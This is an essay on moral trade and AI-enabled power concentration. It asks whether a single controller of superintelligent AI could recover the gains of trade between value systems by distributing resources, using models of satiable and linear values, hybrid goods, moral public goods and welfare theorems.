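# Whether a single controller could recover the gains of moral trade by choosing pluralism

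## The question, and what moral trade is

Moral trade is an exchange between people with different moral views that leaves each of them thinking the world is better or their own duties are better met. It needs at least two parties who each hold something. Some researchers worry that advanced AI could leave one person or small group in control of nearly everything, with nobody left to trade with. But whoever ended up in control might choose pluralism, giving parts of its holdings to people with other values, to use or exchange. The question is whether this would recover the lost gains from moral trade.

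Suppose a single project has built AI systems far more capable than any person, nobody else has anything comparable, and the systems do what the project's leaders tell them. The leaders now decide what happens to the Earth's land and industry and, in time, to the matter and energy of other star systems. Billions of people would use these resources differently: some would leave wild land alone, others would build on it, some would devote a great deal to religious worship, and a few would fill distant galaxies with as many happy minds as physics allows. Today others have to deal with these people because they own property, vote, strike and found charities, but in this scenario nothing forces the leaders to respect their claims. The leaders are a *controller*, a person or small group whose AI-based power no one else can check. The controller can spend everything on its own purposes or assign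 a *share* of its resources to each of several value systems. A *value system* is a set of views about what makes the world better, whether one person holds it or a billion do.

### What counts as a gain

Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) defines the practice as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". Its main example concerns two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to fight poverty abroad. He does not think that animals matter morally, and he eats meat mostly for convenience. Neither would take up the other's cause for its own sake, or not to the extent the other would like, but Paul would not much mind giving up meat, and Victoria could spare some money. They agree that she will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian, and that either can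 end the deal at any time. Through a small sacrifice, Paul gets several hundred more dollars a year to the poor, while Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering for a modest sum.

The definition leaves out some exchanges that do moral good. If two charity directors swap a car for a website redesign, both causes benefit, but the swap depends on their different needs and would have worked equally well if they had the same morals. This distinction is especially important for a controller who already has all the cars and web designers. They have no ordinary reason to trade, so differences in values are nearly the only remaining basis for it.

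Moral trade can work even between opponents. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and her coworker Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two donations would largely cancel out. Both also think well of Oxfam, so they agree to send it the whole $2,000. The deal can still be worthwhile for both if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the two donations as equivalent to $500 for their own side. Each should still accept the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to their own campaign.

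Ord measures what each party gains by scoring every available option twice, once for how choiceworthy it is on each party's moral view. The default option is what happens if they do not trade. Each party will freely accept a trade only if it scores at least as high as the default on that party's own view. Among the options that meet this condition for both parties, an onlooker would hope for one that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other option scores higher on one view without scoring lower on the other.

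Under this procedure, Victoria and Paul's deal would count as a gain for each of them even if both were badly mistaken about ethics. The deal might also harm a third person whose view nobody scored. Ord sets both worries aside to study the gains as the parties themselves judge them, and much confusion about sole controllers comes from forgetting that he did.

Moral trade also depends on the default, meaning what happens if no one trades. Victoria and Paul each begin with an *endowment*, the resources a party holds before any trade, and each can decline a trade and keep using those resources as before. When one controller holds everything, the default is that it uses everything, and no one else has an offer to refuse. Compared with that default, giving resources to people with other values is a transfer, which raises their score and lowers the controller's unless the controller cares about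 them or about what they will do. Moral trade in Ord's sense could begin only afterwards, among the people who received shares, or between them and the controller over what it kept.

### How an AI project could end up as sole controller

Whoever builds AGI, meaning AI that can match people at all intellectual work, has to decide whom or what it obeys. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of such systems might go, says the most obvious answer is the project's own governing board, which would also decide what to do wherever a written constitution was unclear or needed changing. If AI then speeds up AI research enough to produce an "intelligence explosion", the project could reach superintelligence well ahead of everyone else. It might quickly automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed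 and stop them from developing the same technology. It could still give power back, for instance by releasing the models openly or handing them to political leaders, "but that would be the project's choice". The note treats this as a possibility serious enough to plan for. Its likelihood depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how little it relies on outsiders, none of which anyone knows. A private company is the least likely to gain this much power, because its government has far more hard power and can step in. A national project has no government above it, although other countries might win access to the models by threatening war or withholding essential parts of the chip supply chain.

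Gaining control of the world may not require conquest. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that whoever controls superintelligence might control the world because superintelligent labour would soon make up more than 99 percent of the economy. William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote it, described a related path in a 2025 interview with the career-advice group 80,000 Hours. A country slightly ahead of its rivals could build solar farms around the sun, where about a billion times as much energy is available as reaches the Earth. Its rivals would eventually catch up in technology but have only a billionth of the resources, even though no one had attacked them.

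### Why concentrated power might block moral trade

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the case against concentration in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They start by assuming that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value possible. They think it unlikely that people will reach that range by nearly all coming to accept the correct moral view and acting on it. They put more hope in a future where only some people do so, perhaps a small minority, and get much of what they care about by trading with everybody else. If most people want things that require few resources on a cosmic scale, a minority with unusual and expansive aims could get a great deal on terms the majority is happy to accept.

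Concentrated power undermines this hope at its first step, because the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the correct view. The essay counts a group as small as one person in a million as a meaningful minority. If the correct view were that rare and people gained power at random, which is unrealistic, a hundred million people with a say would include about a hundred who hold the correct view. A ruling group of ten would have about one chance in a hundred thousand of including even one.

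Trade would ordinarily reduce the damage from powerful people with poor values, since others could offer them something in return for doing better, much as Victoria does with Paul. A sole controller already owns whatever anyone might offer, so no one can influence it this way.

Concentration of power threatens two different things that can both be called "gains." By Ord's measure, the loss is that people with many different views forgo improvements that each would have welcomed. Forethought counts that loss too, but mainly because nobody can be sure which moral view is correct. The ultimate measure for Forethought is how good the world is, by the correct view, after all the trading is over. A controller who shared generously among a hundred mistaken value systems would do well by Ord's measure but might do very badly by Forethought's.

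One objection to the argument is that trade would be unnecessary. If a controller with superintelligent advisers and as much time as it wanted would work out what is truly valuable and then pursue it, a dictatorship could turn out about as well as any other arrangement. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed something like this, but the essay rejects it. It argues that people who reflect from different starting points and by different methods may well reach very different conclusions, and that many people would not want to act on conclusions their present selves find alien. A ruler picks advisers who share the ruler's outlook and asks them how to carry it out, but seldom asks whether it is mistaken.

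Another reply is that the controller need not have the right values, as long as it knows that it may lack them. A critic of MacAskill argued along these lines on an online forum, writing that whoever takes over the world could deliberately set up new mechanisms for moral progress with the help of AI, provided they were wise enough to care about their own moral progress. The critic accepted that spread-out power and competition have apparently served moral progress better in the past, but doubted that this would continue, since AI-driven persuasion might wreck public debate in a world of many powers too.

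The critic made this reply about moral progress. On trade, the critic pointed instead to acausal cooperation, in which agents who never interact each act on their reasoning about what the others would do. But the reply extends easily to ordinary trade, where it is more interesting. If the problem with sole control is a shortage of trading partners, the controller can create some.

### The argument in four premises

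Spelled out, the extended reply looks like this:

1. When people with different values each hold resources, they can reach outcomes that each judges better than what they could have achieved separately.
2. A controller can bring such holders into being by dividing its resources among value systems.
3. A controller would choose to do so.
4. The division would last long enough for the gains to arrive.

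Therefore, sole control need not cost the world the gains of moral trade.

The forum reply directly supports only the second premise. The third is easy to overlook because the reply assumes it by requiring the winner to be "sufficiently wise", but a controller that could share might not choose to. Even if the controller is wise at the time of the division, that does not secure the fourth premise, because it may change its mind later, or die and leave its power to someone less wise.

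The second premise may also depend on the fourth. Paul's diet is his own, so Victoria has to offer him something to change it. Suppose instead that a controller gives a community ten star systems but can take them back at any time. The community can make plans and sign agreements with its neighbours, but each agreement depends on the controller's continued consent. It is debatable whether the community holds the star systems in the sense that the first premise requires, or merely has the use of them.

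In the 80,000 Hours interview, the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, imagined how a division between two sets of values might last. Each would get half of all star systems, and AIs would be sent out to each half so fast that nobody could overtake them. If settled star systems are easy to defend, which MacAskill thought plausible but uncertain, the split would hold indefinitely. MacAskill added that the two sides might still trade, but that the outcome would depend on what each side started with. A controller who divided the star systems this way would therefore be setting the terms of every later trade, including trades over things that nobody yet wants.

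### Satiable and linear values

How hard the premises are to satisfy depends heavily on what people would do with more resources once they already had a lot. Values are *satiable* if a small part of all resources meets them almost fully. Forethought gives the example of people with fairly ordinary moral ideas who want a flourishing, recognisably human society. The Milky Way would be ample for them, and other galaxies would add little. Values are *linear* if each further unit of resources counts as much as the last. A total utilitarian, who judges a world by the sum of wellbeing in it, will usually think that two galaxies full of happy beings are twice as good as one. Linear values can also be selfish or simply odd, such as a desire to own as many galaxies as possible.

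Suppose a controller has a thousand galaxies and can either include or ignore a second group. If the controller's values are linear and the group's are satiable, the controller loses a thousandth of what it cares about by giving away one galaxy, and the group gets nearly everything it wants. If the controller's values are satiable, it can keep one galaxy and give away the other 999 with almost no loss. Either way, the controller loses little of what it cares about by sharing, so the third premise requires only a little goodwill.

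The case is much harder when both sides have linear values and want different things. The controller loses another thousandth of its total with each galaxy it gives away, so it loses half in an even split. Once each group has its share, the two have little to offer each other, because one can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it. They would do better if they could find a hybrid good, which scores well on both views at once. If one group prizes happiness and the other wisdom, for example, a hybrid good could be a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. Forethought doubts that linear views will often have such hybrids, since the best use of resources on each view is likely to be highly specific.

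We also can't tell today which case a future controller would fall into. Most people's wants look satiable now because most people are still short of things that satisfy them quickly, like comfort, health and security. Once someone is rich enough to meet those wants, any linear preferences they have, noble or not, determine how they use the rest of their wealth. A future controller would be richer than anyone in history, so someone who sincerely says now that one galaxy is more than enough might find uses for a thousand once they owned them.

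## Where the gains from moral trade come from

Two groups can both gain from a trade when each holds something the other values more. How much they gain depends on how their values differ. Some differences let each side gain a few percent, while others could multiply what each side gets by a thousand or more. A controller who divided its resources among groups could recover only the gains that those groups' values make possible.

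### Different places, materials, dates and risks

Groups would still have some reasons to trade even in a civilisation that had invented nearly everything. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that some groups might want star systems with rocky, habitable planets, while others would want to preserve especially beautiful regions of space. Some might treasure our own solar system, while others wouldn't care where their resources were. Suppose two groups each start with half of the habitable planets and half of the beautiful regions, and one wants only the planets while the other wants only the beautiful regions. By swapping, each doubles its holding of what it wants. Three groups with three separate wants could triple theirs. If the partners start with equal shares, this kind of trade can multiply each one's holding of what it wants by at most the number of partners, and real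 gains would be smaller because wants overlap.

Such trades already happen between parties who hold the same value at different strengths. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. The political scientist Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, counts this as a moral trade and notes that more than 140 similar swaps have followed.

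Groups may also differ in how soon they want things. One might want to benefit people who are alive now, while another doesn't mind when its resources arrive. If the impatient group values goods 2 percent less for each year of delay, it values one unit of energy today as much as about seven and a half units a century from now. The patient group would trade them one for one, so any rate in between benefits both. Over a thousand years, the impatient group's rate rises to roughly 600 million to one. This source of gain has no fixed limit, but it needs promises that hold for a very long time. Forethought thinks that superintelligence could make such contracts possible.

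Groups can also gain from trade when their attitudes to risk differ. Even a very advanced civilisation might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant region. Suppose a cautious group has a claim to four distant galaxies, with a 50 percent chance that all four are occupied, and a bolder group owns one galaxy that is certainly free. The bolder group values the claim at two galaxies, and the cautious group prefers the certain one, so both gain by swapping. Trades based on disagreements about the facts would be less common, because superintelligent advisers would tend to give everyone similar forecasts.

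### When one side is easily satisfied

Larger gains are possible when one side has satiable values and the other has linear values. Suppose there are a thousand galaxies, people with common-sense values own 99 percent of each, and total utilitarians own the remaining 1 percent. The majority could take the whole Milky Way and give up everything else. The utilitarians would go from the equivalent of 10 galaxies to 999, almost a hundredfold gain.

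The majority gains much less. It already had nearly all of the Milky Way, so its wants were almost fully met, and the trade adds only the last 1 percent. The majority gives up little that it values in the deal, but it could also easily turn the deal down. The utilitarians would give up a great deal for the 989 extra galaxies, but they own very little that the majority still wants.

Trade also produces gains when both sides have diminishing returns. For example, two religions might each own a galaxy and want temples in both, with the first temples in each galaxy counting most. Suppose the value a religion gets from its temples in a galaxy rises with the square root of the resources spent on them. If each religion fills its own galaxy, each scores 1. If they share both galaxies equally, each scores about 0.71 per galaxy, or 1.41 in total, a gain of 41 percent. The gain is larger if returns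 diminish faster. If value rises with the logarithm of one plus the resources spent, and each galaxy contains a million units of resources, sharing raises each religion's score by about 90 percent.

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) compared these two kinds of returns for two value systems with equal resources and likewise found larger gains in the logarithmic case. The paper models cooperation between agents in parts of the universe that can never affect each other, but the same arithmetic applies to agents that can interact.

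### Hybrid goods

When both sides have linear values and want the same kind of resources, the obvious way to gain is to build a hybrid good. Suppose one person cares only about pleasure, another cares only about freedom, and each owns a galaxy. Without trade, each would score their own galaxy at 1 and the other's at close to 0. Now suppose they can design a hybrid society that achieves a fraction *h* of the best possible result on both views, and they build it in both galaxies. Each then scores 2*h*. The trade is worthwhile only if *h* is more than a half, and since *h* can't be more than 1, neither can more than double their score.

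This limit applies to each party when they start with equal holdings. With unequal holdings, the smaller party can gain more. Suppose the lover of freedom owns only 1 percent of all resources, the lover of pleasure owns the rest, and a hybrid society scores 90 percent on both views. If a tenth of all resources went to the hybrid society and the rest to pleasure, the lover of pleasure would score 0.9 plus 0.09, or 0.99, the same as before. The lover of freedom's score would rise ninefold, from 0.01 to 0.09. The combined score can still only double, because it is 1 before the trade and at most 2 after it.

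Adding partners raises the maximum possible gain but makes the hybrid harder to find. A hundred equal partners could each gain a hundredfold only if one kind of society were nearly ideal on a hundred different views. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor doubt that such a society would usually exist.

Pelc's work suggests a case where it might. A vegetarian who doesn't care about software can promise to avoid proprietary programs if an open-source advocate who doesn't care about diet promises to avoid meat. Pelc argues that if everyone had one "pet issue" and was indifferent to all others, trade could bring the population as much moral satisfaction as complete agreement on a single issue. Each person would follow everyone else's rule, assuming that there were no transaction costs and that no two issues overlapped.

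When a hundred people keep a hundred rules, the result is in effect a hundred-way hybrid good. This is possible because each rule governs a small part of life, so someone can avoid meat and proprietary software on the same afternoon. A total utilitarian who wants every atom of a galaxy in its best arrangement leaves no room for other people's rules. The scope for hybrid goods therefore depends on whether future value systems concern a few features of a world or all of it. Forethought gives a hopeful example of the more limited kind. If most people care little about the welfare of digital beings but could improve it with little sacrifice, a minority who do care could bargain for much better treatment.

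People may not make all the moral trades available to them. Before the 2024 presidential election, Pelc ran two survey experiments with a combined 4,300 Americans, asking about deals with their opponents over party politics or abortion. Large majorities were open to such deals, but people with stronger views were less willing, and many doubted that the other side would keep its word. Pelc also notes that a moral trader would always prefer the other party to simply share their beliefs. A controller who owns everything is close to that position, since all resources serve its values without anyone else having to agree.

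### Moral public goods

The largest gains in the literature come from things that nearly everyone values a little. A moral public good, such as an end to extreme poverty, is something that many people want for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. The idea goes back at least to Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Friedman was distressed by the sight of poverty and wrote, "I am benefited equally whether I or someone else pays for its alleviation". Everyone might be willing to contribute if everyone else did, but not otherwise.

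Hochman and Rodgers formalized this idea in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969). In their theory, giving money to the poor can make the rich better off by their own standards. *The Hardest of All the Problems*, a history of the theory, traces it from the University of Virginia to the Urban Institute in the early 1970s. Paul Christiano later coined the term "moral public good".

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor apply the idea to a society where a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves ("self-sims") or with something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations ("consensium"). Nobody cares about other people's self-sims. Each person's score is

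*x* + *m*·*y*

where *x* is what they spend on their own self-sims, *y* is what everyone together spends on consensium, and *m* is how much they value a unit of consensium compared with a unit of self-sims. Since *m* is less than 1, anyone acting alone will spend everything on self-sims. But if *N* people agree to act together, each unit that one person gives up comes with a unit from everybody else. That person loses 1 and gains *m*·*N*. The agreement leaves them no worse off as long as *m*·*N* is at least 1, which means that

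*N* ≥ 1/*m*.

In the million-person example, people value consensium a thousandth as much as self-sims, so *m* is 0.001. Without an agreement, each person scores 1. If they all switch to consensium, each scores 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000. Everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards, although nobody has become less selfish. The gain depends on the number of people. With ten thousand, each would score 10 after switching, and with a hundred, each would score 0.1, which is worse than having no agreement.

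A hybrid good gives many equal partners a large gain only if it is close to ideal on every view. A moral public good can be a thousand times worse than each person's favourite use of resources and still produce a large gain, as long as enough people value it a little. Linear values make hybrids hard to find but help with moral public goods, because people value each extra unit of consensium as much as the last, however much they fund.

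Forethought also works through a more detailed case with $100 trillion and ten billion people. People now want "basics" too, such as food and shelter, which have steeply diminishing returns. If *b* is spending on basics, each person's score is

√*b* + 0.025*x* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*y*.

The same preferences lead to very different spending depending on who holds the money and whether they can act together:

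| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, uncoordinated | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The dictator spends $400 on basics, the point at which another dollar of them would add less than the 0.025 that a dollar of self-sims adds, and spends the rest on self-sims. Without coordination, each of the ten billion people has $10,000 and reasons the same way, so each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-sims. With coordination, when one person gives an extra dollar to consensium, everyone else does too. The resulting ten billion dollars adds 0.05 to that person's score, which is more than a dollar of self-sims adds, and more than a dollar of basics adds after the first $100.

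The gain here is smaller than in the million-person example. Each person's score rises from 260 without coordination to 505 with it, slightly less than double. People in this case value self-sims five billion times as much as consensium, so the switch would break even with five billion people, and the population of ten billion is only twice that.

The dictator has no comparable reason to switch. Spending almost everything on self-sims gives the dictator a score of about 2.5 trillion, compared with about 520 for spending it on consensium. This is true even if the dictator has exactly the same values as everyone else, because one person's slight concern for consensium counts only once.

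### Free-riding and taxation

An agreement that benefits everyone can still fail because of free-riding. Suppose everyone else in the million-person society has switched to consensium. Someone who holds out keeps a galaxy of self-sims, worth 1, and still benefits from the consensium that other people fund, worth just under 1,000. They end up with almost 1,001, compared with 1,000 if they had joined. Holding out is also better if nobody else contributes, so everyone holds out and ends up with 1. Moral public goods are especially vulnerable to free-riding because there is no way to stop someone benefiting from the knowledge that, say, poverty has ended.

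Free-riding is mostly a problem of large groups. In Hochman and Rodgers's example, Mutt earns $10,000, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff has more. If they were the only two people, Mutt would probably give Jeff some money. In a large population, every Mutt can leave the giving to the others. Hochman and Rodgers suggest that this temptation may be the reason for having a government at all.

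A tax solves the problem by removing the option to hold out. Everyone in the million-person society could vote for a tax that spends all their galaxies on consensium, since it would raise the value each of them gets from 1 to 1,000. For this reason, even Friedman, a famous opponent of big government, accepted taxation to relieve poverty. But he worried that a majority might also tax an unwilling minority for its own benefit, and he saw no remedy except voters' self-restraint. A majority can also make a minority pay for goods the minority doesn't value, while the minority's favourite goods go unfunded.

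According to Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, people who already give voluntarily will cut their donations by a dollar for every dollar the government transfers in their place. A tax therefore adds nothing until it is large enough to drive private giving to zero, unless it changes the incentive to donate. This doesn't affect the million-person example, where nobody was giving to begin with, but it could matter in a society of moderate altruists.

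The government must also find out what people want, and people may try to avoid paying by pretending to care less than they do. In *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, Ledyard and Groves (1977) proposed a rule for taxing and spending that could still produce an efficient result in a model where people can do this.

Avoiding compulsion would be better, and Forethought at first expected superintelligence to make that possible. One candidate is an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. A contract that requires everybody to sign fails if one person refuses or makes a mistake, but if it requires only 90 percent, each person can hope that enough others will sign without them. Forethought modelled a thousand people who value consensium 1 percent as much as self-sims and need 900 signatures. In equilibrium, each person signs with about 89.5 percent probability, and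 the contract succeeds only about a third of the time.

Larger populations can do better, but only if the gains are very large. With 100 million people who value consensium 0.1 percent as much as self-sims, the contract succeeds 99 percent of the time. If they value it only 0.001 percent as much, its chance of success falls to 0.001 percent, even though each signatory would get $900 of benefit for $1. Paying people a small bonus for signing a contract that fails doesn't help much, because people are tempted to stay out of a contract that succeeds.

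Advanced technology might create new ways to free-ride. Someone who expected such a contract could alter their own mind so that they no longer cared about consensium. Nobody would then ask them to pay, and they would still get what they had wanted before the change. The organisers could respond by requiring everyone who had ever cared to pay, but then each side would try to commit itself first. Forethought remains open to a voluntary solution, perhaps one with several rounds, but for now it prefers a government with the power to tax.

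### When wider distribution doesn't help

So far, the model's results favour spreading resources widely and letting people tax themselves. Forethought is unsure how general these results are, because they depend on people's preferences.

People might give a fixed share of their budget to shared causes, regardless of how much good their giving does. People behave roughly this way today, since donors who learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought seldom give a much larger share of their income. If everyone always gave 5 percent to moral causes, those causes would get 5 percent of the world's resources whether one person or ten billion people held the resources, and coordination would make no difference.

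If people have diminishing returns on both their private goods and the shared good, the dictator looks better. Suppose each person's score is √*x* + *k*√*y*, where *k* is again the weight they put on the shared good. Forethought's conditions imply that a dictator spends *k*² dollars on the shared good for every dollar of private spending. Among *N* uncoordinated people the figure is *k*²/*N*, and among *N* coordinated people it is *k*²*N*. With ten thousand people and *k* at 0.1, the share of all resources spent on the shared good is about 1 percent under the dictator, about a millionth in the uncoordinated crowd, and 99 percent in the coordinated crowd. The dictator spends a larger share than the uncoordinated crowd because one person's private wants run into diminishing returns much sooner than ten thousand people's do.

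This fits a 1997 result in economics. Itaya, de Meza and Myles showed that when people contribute voluntarily to a single public good, equal incomes do not maximise social welfare. *Should Income Inequality be Praised?*, a working paper that builds on their result, shows that the result can fail when there are several public goods, so making incomes more equal may raise welfare.

A dictator can even fund more of the shared good than a perfectly coordinated population would. Suppose each person wants one unit of resources for themselves and has no private use for more. Out of a thousand units, a dictator keeps one and spends 999 on the shared good. If a hundred people hold the resources, and each values a unit of the shared good at less than a hundredth of a unit of their private wants, they will spend the first hundred units on themselves and the other 900 on the shared good. A controller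 with modest personal wants and some concern for what others value would therefore do rather well in this case.

Coordination also doesn't guarantee that people fund the most widely shared good. In an example from Forethought, a billion of the world's ten billion people are nationalists of the same country. They value their nation's benefit at 0.01 per unit and consensium at 0.0001. Joining with each other multiplies the value of each unit they give by ten million, while joining with everyone would multiply it by only one million, so they fund the nation. Other coalitions might pay for excessive punishment of wrongdoers or leave vast regions of space empty as nature reserves, and a group with common aims may also be easier to threaten. The members of such coalitions have gained by Ord's measure, but the world may be no better off.

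### Do linear values leave anything to trade?

Moral public goods help people with linear values only if they share some secondary aim. Otherwise, they still have to look for hybrids. This case could be important because people with linear values may end up owning most of the universe. Forethought expects people with satiable values to sell most of their resources, since they would rather have something safe near Earth than gamble on distant galaxies. It adds that a person's values can be linear in practice even if their concern for the good eventually levels off. If the universe already contains far more good than anyone can affect, the value they place on any good they add will be nearly proportional to the amount.

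*Convergence and Compromise* argues that linear views rarely have good hybrids. If so, people who hold these views have little to trade. People with similar views may have even less to trade than people with different ones. For example, Annie and Bob both care most about religious worship, but they worship different gods, and no single act of worship can satisfy both. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Forethought suggests that either Annie or Bob could gain more from a deal with Claudia than with the other.

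In *Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 defence of markets and democracy, Goldstein and Salib reply that this treats the total amount to be divided as fixed. People who agree on nothing can still specialise and share inventions. One civilisation might work on propulsion while another works out how to turn matter into computers. Each year of delay puts more of the universe permanently out of reach, so both could use more of it if they exchanged their results. If each could use 10 percent more galaxies as a result, each would be 10 percent better off by its own standards, because it values galaxies linearly. Both could gain even if one were better at everything, as long as that one concentrated on the work where its advantage was largest and the other on the work where its disadvantage was smallest.

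This is a good answer to the claim that linear parties have no reason to trade, but a much weaker argument for having separate owners. The gain comes from dividing up work, as in Ord's example of the two charity directors who swap a car for a website. It would be just as large if both civilisations had the same values. A controller could assign one team of AIs to propulsion and another to computing, then use both results everywhere, without needing to give either team a galaxy.

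Separate ownership would matter if independent owners did this work better than one owner's teams. Goldstein and Salib give some reasons to think so. Much of the knowledge an economy relies on is in people's heads, and they may be unable to put it into words until they face real choices at real prices. The Soviet Union's planners did badly without such prices. Competition also rewards firms that innovate and replaces those that don't.

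It is unclear how much of this would apply to a controller with superintelligent AI. A controller pursuing only its own aims would have little need to discover what other consumers want, though one that meant to serve them would need to know. A controller could also set up rival research teams and reward the successful ones. Goldstein and Salib argue that even an ideal AI planner could not improve on a well-functioning market, because economic theory implies that no one in such a market can be made better off without making someone else worse off. At most, this shows that the planner could not do better than the market, and it might still match it. The underlying theorem also takes technology as given, so it doesn't show whether a planner or a market would produce more inventions.

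Independent owners have one advantage over a controller's teams, which is that they can pursue ideas the controller thinks are worthless or dangerous to its position. This could be valuable while much remains to be discovered. Goldstein and Salib allow that useful inventions might eventually run out, after which specialising in research would give nobody a reason to trade.

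## What it would take for a sole owner to reproduce those gains

Economists call an allocation of resources *Pareto efficient* if it is Pareto optimal in Ord's sense. A sole owner can meet this standard just by using everything for its favourite purpose. Any other use is worse in its view, so no change can help others without hurting the owner. The one exception is an owner with resources it has no use for, since it could give those away without losing anything it values.

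There can therefore be no gains from trade left even when one person owns everything and eight billion others own nothing. A controller that has other uses for its resources but divides them anyway is making a gift.

To reproduce the gains of moral trade, the controller would have to use gifts or commands to bring about roughly what several owners would have reached by trading.

Goldstein and Salib worry less than most about unequal starting points. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie once had enormous leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute, and a democratic government can break up a firm that grows too powerful. Neither remedy works against a controller, because would-be inventors have no laboratories or materials of their own and there is no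 government above the controller. The initial distribution of property therefore lasts unless the controller changes it.

### The welfare theorems

By the first welfare theorem, competitive markets lead to Pareto efficient outcomes if nobody is big enough to influence prices, there is a market for everything people want, buyers know what they are getting, people care only about the goods they themselves end up with, and everyone always wants a little more of something.

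By the second welfare theorem, markets can reach any Pareto efficient outcome if people start with the right endowments. This can fail when people's wants have thresholds, as when a group wants a whole galaxy left untouched and sees no point in leaving half of one untouched. The endowments also have to be lump sums, meaning that nothing people do or say can change how much they get.

The second welfare theorem is the formal case for a controller to distribute resources and then let people trade them. But the outcome depends heavily on the initial distribution. If most people start with almost nothing, trade can reach an efficient outcome that leaves them just as poor.

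Moral values also fit the assumptions badly. Victoria cares about what Paul eats, not just what she eats, so his diet is what economists call an externality. Ordinary prices can handle a swap of planets for nebulae, but they leave out externalities. Goldstein and Salib answer with the economist Ronald Coase's idea that if bargaining were costless and everyone had perfect information, people would negotiate an efficient outcome whoever initially held the rights. They expect AI to bring the world closer to this ideal by making it cheaper to verify quality, detect fraud and enforce contracts. The main remaining question would be who starts with what, which is already the main question under a sole controller.

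### An example with a hundred units

Suppose there are 100 units of resources, one near Earth and 99 far away. A wants only the near unit. B and the controller, C, have linear values and don't mind where their resources are, but each sees no value in what the other would build. Everyone's score is the percentage they get of what they want. If C keeps everything, C scores 100 and the others score 0.

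If the three had started as equals, each with a third of the near unit and 33 far units, each would score 33.3 before trading. A has no use for far units, while B and C would each give up their third of the near unit for anything more than a third of a far unit. So A buys the rest of the near unit and scores 100. If A pays with all 33 of its far units, B and C get 16.5 each and finish with 49.5.

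They might get less. At a price of 10 far units for one near unit, A would spend fewer than 7 far units and keep about 26 that it will never use. Nobody would want to trade further at that price, yet about a quarter of all resources would go unused. The first welfare theorem fails here because A, once it has the near unit, has no use for more of anything. People with satiable values give up little by sharing, but they also have little reason to sell what they don't need. The waste would disappear if A gave its spare units away.

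C could also satisfy A without any trading. If C gives A the near unit and keeps the rest, A scores 100, C scores 99 and B scores 0. The total is 199, the same as after the best trade among equals. Adding the scores assumes that a point matters equally whoever gets it, which none of the three has to accept, but it shows where the gains come from. Giving A the whole near unit lowers B and C's combined score by one point and raises A's by 100. Splitting the far units between B and C only moves points from one to the other. By this measure, a controller who satisfies A and leaves B with nothing has recovered the whole gain from trade.

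B's prospects improve if a hybrid good is available. Suppose B and C each value a unit of it at 90 percent of a unit of their favourite use. As equals, they would buy out A and put all 99 far units into the hybrid, and each one's score would rise from 49.5 to 89.1. As sole owner, C could also put all 99 units into the hybrid, and B would score 89.1 without owning anything.

| Arrangement | A | B | C | Total |
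|---|---|---|---|---|
| C keeps everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal thirds, no trade | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Equal thirds, best trade | 100 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 199 |
| C gives A the near unit | 100 | 0 | 99 | 199 |
| A has the near unit, hybrid on the rest | 100 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 278.2 |

C gains 55.8 points by moving to the last row if it starts as one of three equals, but gives up 10.9 if it starts as sole owner. It would readily accept the deal as an equal, but as sole owner it would need some reason to be generous.

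It would not need to be very generous, however. If C gives B a unit outright, C loses one point for each point B gains. If C instead turns one of its own units into the hybrid, C loses 0.1 and B gains 0.9, so B gains nine points for each point C loses. More generally, if the hybrid achieves a fraction *h* of the best possible result on both views, B gains *h*/(1 − *h*) points for each point C loses. This is a better ratio than an outright gift whenever *h* is more than a half, the same threshold as for a trade between equals.

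### Letting people trade or planning the result

C knew what everyone wanted in this example, so C could have worked out where trading would lead and handed out the result without any trade. Trade is also unnecessary in the second welfare theorem, because any efficient outcome can itself serve as the starting endowments. A controller who knows which outcome it wants can deliver it directly. The case for endowing people and letting them trade therefore depends mostly on what the controller doesn't know.

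Both approaches have supporters. Guthmann's *In Defense of ASI Socialism* (2026) proposes taking long-term control of capital away from all humans just before superintelligence arrives. The state would hold the capital briefly, then cede control to a superintelligence whose constitution required equal distribution. The AI could use markets if it found them helpful.

A commenter on Guthmann's post raised an alternative from the AI 2040 scenario, where everyone gets an equal share of the reachable universe and may sell it. Very roughly, each person would own an Earth-sized piece of the swarm of solar collectors around the sun, a star in the Milky Way and a galaxy. The commenter suggested letting people sell these separately, so that those who value the long-term future could buy most of the stars and galaxies.

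Guthmann isn't troubled by the inefficiency of planning, because even a planned economy only 1 percent as efficient as a capitalist one with the same technology could give everyone a very good standard of living. This seems right for people with satiable values, but people with linear values would lose 99 percent of what they could have had.

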